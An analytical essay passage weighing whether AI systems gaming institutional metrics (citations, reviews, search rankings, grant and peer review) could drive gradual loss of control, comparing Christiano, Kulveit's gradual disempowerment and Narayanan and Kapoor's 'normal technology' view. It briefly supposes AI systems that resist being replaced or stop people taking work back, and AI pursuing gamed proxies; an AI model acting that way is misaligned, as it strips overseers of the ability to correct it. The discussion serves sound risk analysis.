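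Some of the tools for such a reversal already exist. AI can help find invented references, and the best detectors of generated text make few mistakes on ordinary writing. But institutions haven't always used the tools they have. Researchers have asked Google for years to make citation profiles more transparent, and many journals earn a fee from every paper they accept. Shulman's argument is therefore most convincing where gaming harms someone who can stop it. It applies to Google's search rankings, because Google loses users if the results get worse, but not to citation counts, which no single institution controls.

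People also have to be able to tell whether a repair works. If they can test a better metric that an AI system proposes, they can keep it if it succeeds. Otherwise, they can only judge whether the proposal looks convincing, which is another proxy. The disagreement between Christiano and Shulman depends largely on how often people will be able to run a real test.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano gives three reasons why it might be hard to take work back from AI. There may be no other efficient way to do the work, people may be unsure whether things are going badly, and the AI systems may be able to stop people from taking it back. The first two reasons have small counterparts today. A conference with 60,000 submissions can't easily return to reviewing without AI, and its organisers can't tell exactly which reviews people wrote. Nothing in the six cases resembles the third reason.

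### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another slow route to disaster that also doesn't require any AI to seek power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. It suggests that this dependence may matter more.

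A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be able to ignore them too. In the US, about 60% of national income has long gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, people would lose the wages that pay for most of this spending, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

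Culture has a similar safeguard. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so the worst tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. AI systems could keep spreading these ideologies without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one system to correct another can just move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. arXiv's rule on survey papers similarly moved work onto peer reviewers, though on a much smaller scale.

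The six cases support one step of this argument, that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people and that AI can pursue those rewards more effectively. They don't test the central claim about dependence, because people still write or commission most of the papers, buy the products and award the grants. Research comes closest to a test, because some AI systems write papers that other AI systems review. If universities and funders acted on the review scores without anyone reading the papers, the scores would be almost the only way human interests could influence the outcome.

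Kulveit and colleagues want to monitor the process with measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These would also be proxies that could be gamed. For example, a company that wanted to look human-led could have an employee sign every decision its software made.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows the process, such as organised resistance and political conflict. The six cases contain plenty of resistance, including arXiv's cap and journals' refusal of formulaic papers. But people also resist the defences, as researchers did when the European Research Council planned longer bans on reapplying.

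Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken resistance, because companies and states that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. This is plausible for companies in a competitive market, but less so for a preprint server or a public funder, which won't go out of business for being slower than its rivals. Despite his objection, Jedlička thinks fear of very powerful AI could suddenly disrupt society, even before such AI exists.

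### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

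A tool from the health software company Epic shows the reason for caution, because its good test scores were a poor guide to its usefulness even without anyone gaming them. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests partly measured how well the tool could repeat a doctor's existing diagnosis.

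Narayanan and Kapoor also think that regulators can respond when automated systems fail. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists "pollution of the information ecosystem" among the likely harms of AI, along with growing inequality and loss of social trust. It treats these harms as extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and describes AI as an amplifier of what people and organisations already do for their own benefit. This view fits the six cases better than Christiano's account does.

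But slow adoption protects institutions that maintain metrics much less than it protects hospitals. A hospital can decide not to buy a prediction tool, but arXiv's authors decided for themselves to write with AI, and arXiv had to deal with the result. An institution that accepts material from the public is exposed as soon as the earliest adopters use a technology, even if its own staff never use it. Slow adoption can still keep a hospital or safety regulator from relying on an easily gamed metric to make its decisions, which would be more dangerous.

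Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintains that the framework is correct unless there is a sudden break, for example because AI begins to improve itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say that existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They call resilience, the ability to cope with failures that nobody prevented, the most neglected defence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect pressure on institutions, and differ from these writers mainly on how much time people will have to adapt.

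### What a disaster would also need

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some critical event causes a catastrophe. Gamed metrics could probably contribute to this only if they guided vital systems, they failed at the same time, there was no fallback, and people noticed the damage too late.

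None of the six metrics directly controls a vital system such as medicine, food supply, banking or defence. Medicine comes closest, because doctors' guidelines rely on published papers, and a false finding that reached a guideline could harm many patients. But guideline panels normally weigh many studies, and a new drug has to go through clinical trials. A weak paper about vitamin D and depression has to pass several other checks before it changes anyone's treatment.

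Failures are more dangerous when they happen together, because institutions can usually cover for one another. Suppose six institutions each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in any given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all six fail in the same year is one in a million. If there is also a 2% chance each year that a new AI model defeats every institution's filters and causes all six to fail, the chance is at least 2%.

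The six cases come closer to meeting this condition than to meeting any of the others. Cheap text from a handful of similar models reached journals, funders and review sites within a few years. The metrics also depend on one another. For example, a funder that stops trusting proposals will rely more on publications and citations. So far, though, the metrics have come under pressure together much more than they have failed together. Editors still reject most of the weakest manuscripts, and unedited AI articles on unknown websites still rank badly in search results.

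All six cases have a fallback. A hiring committee can read a candidate's papers, a funder can hold interviews, and a shop can give more weight to verified purchases. These options are slower and more expensive, so they can't replace the metric everywhere, but they limit the damage where a decision matters most. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues more generally that defences against AI risks are more robust when they are spread across society than when they rely on a single chokepoint.

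The human skills needed as a fallback can also decay. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon take over. A field that trained no new reviewers for ten years couldn't quickly return to human review, even if everyone wanted it to. The loss would be even harder to reverse if AI systems had aims of their own and resisted being replaced, as in Part II of Christiano's scenario.

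People have often noticed gaming late. Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete bought reviews, and papers that resemble paper-mill products had been spreading through cancer research for about two decades. In the NAVER search experiment, the accuracy of the answers did not reveal that AI pages were taking over the results. But late discovery in these cases still allowed at least partial repair. Amazon can delete a review and a journal can retract a paper, although neither can undo every decision based on that review or paper. A catastrophe would require harm that becomes permanent before anyone discovers it.

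A medicines regulator could meet all four conditions if most of its human specialists had left and it approved drugs using trial reports that the same AI model had written and checked. An error common to every report could then affect many patients before anyone noticed a pattern. Even in this extreme case, fairly modest precautions would help. The regulator could check the reports with an unrelated model, or keep enough specialists to reanalyse a random sample of the trials from the original data.
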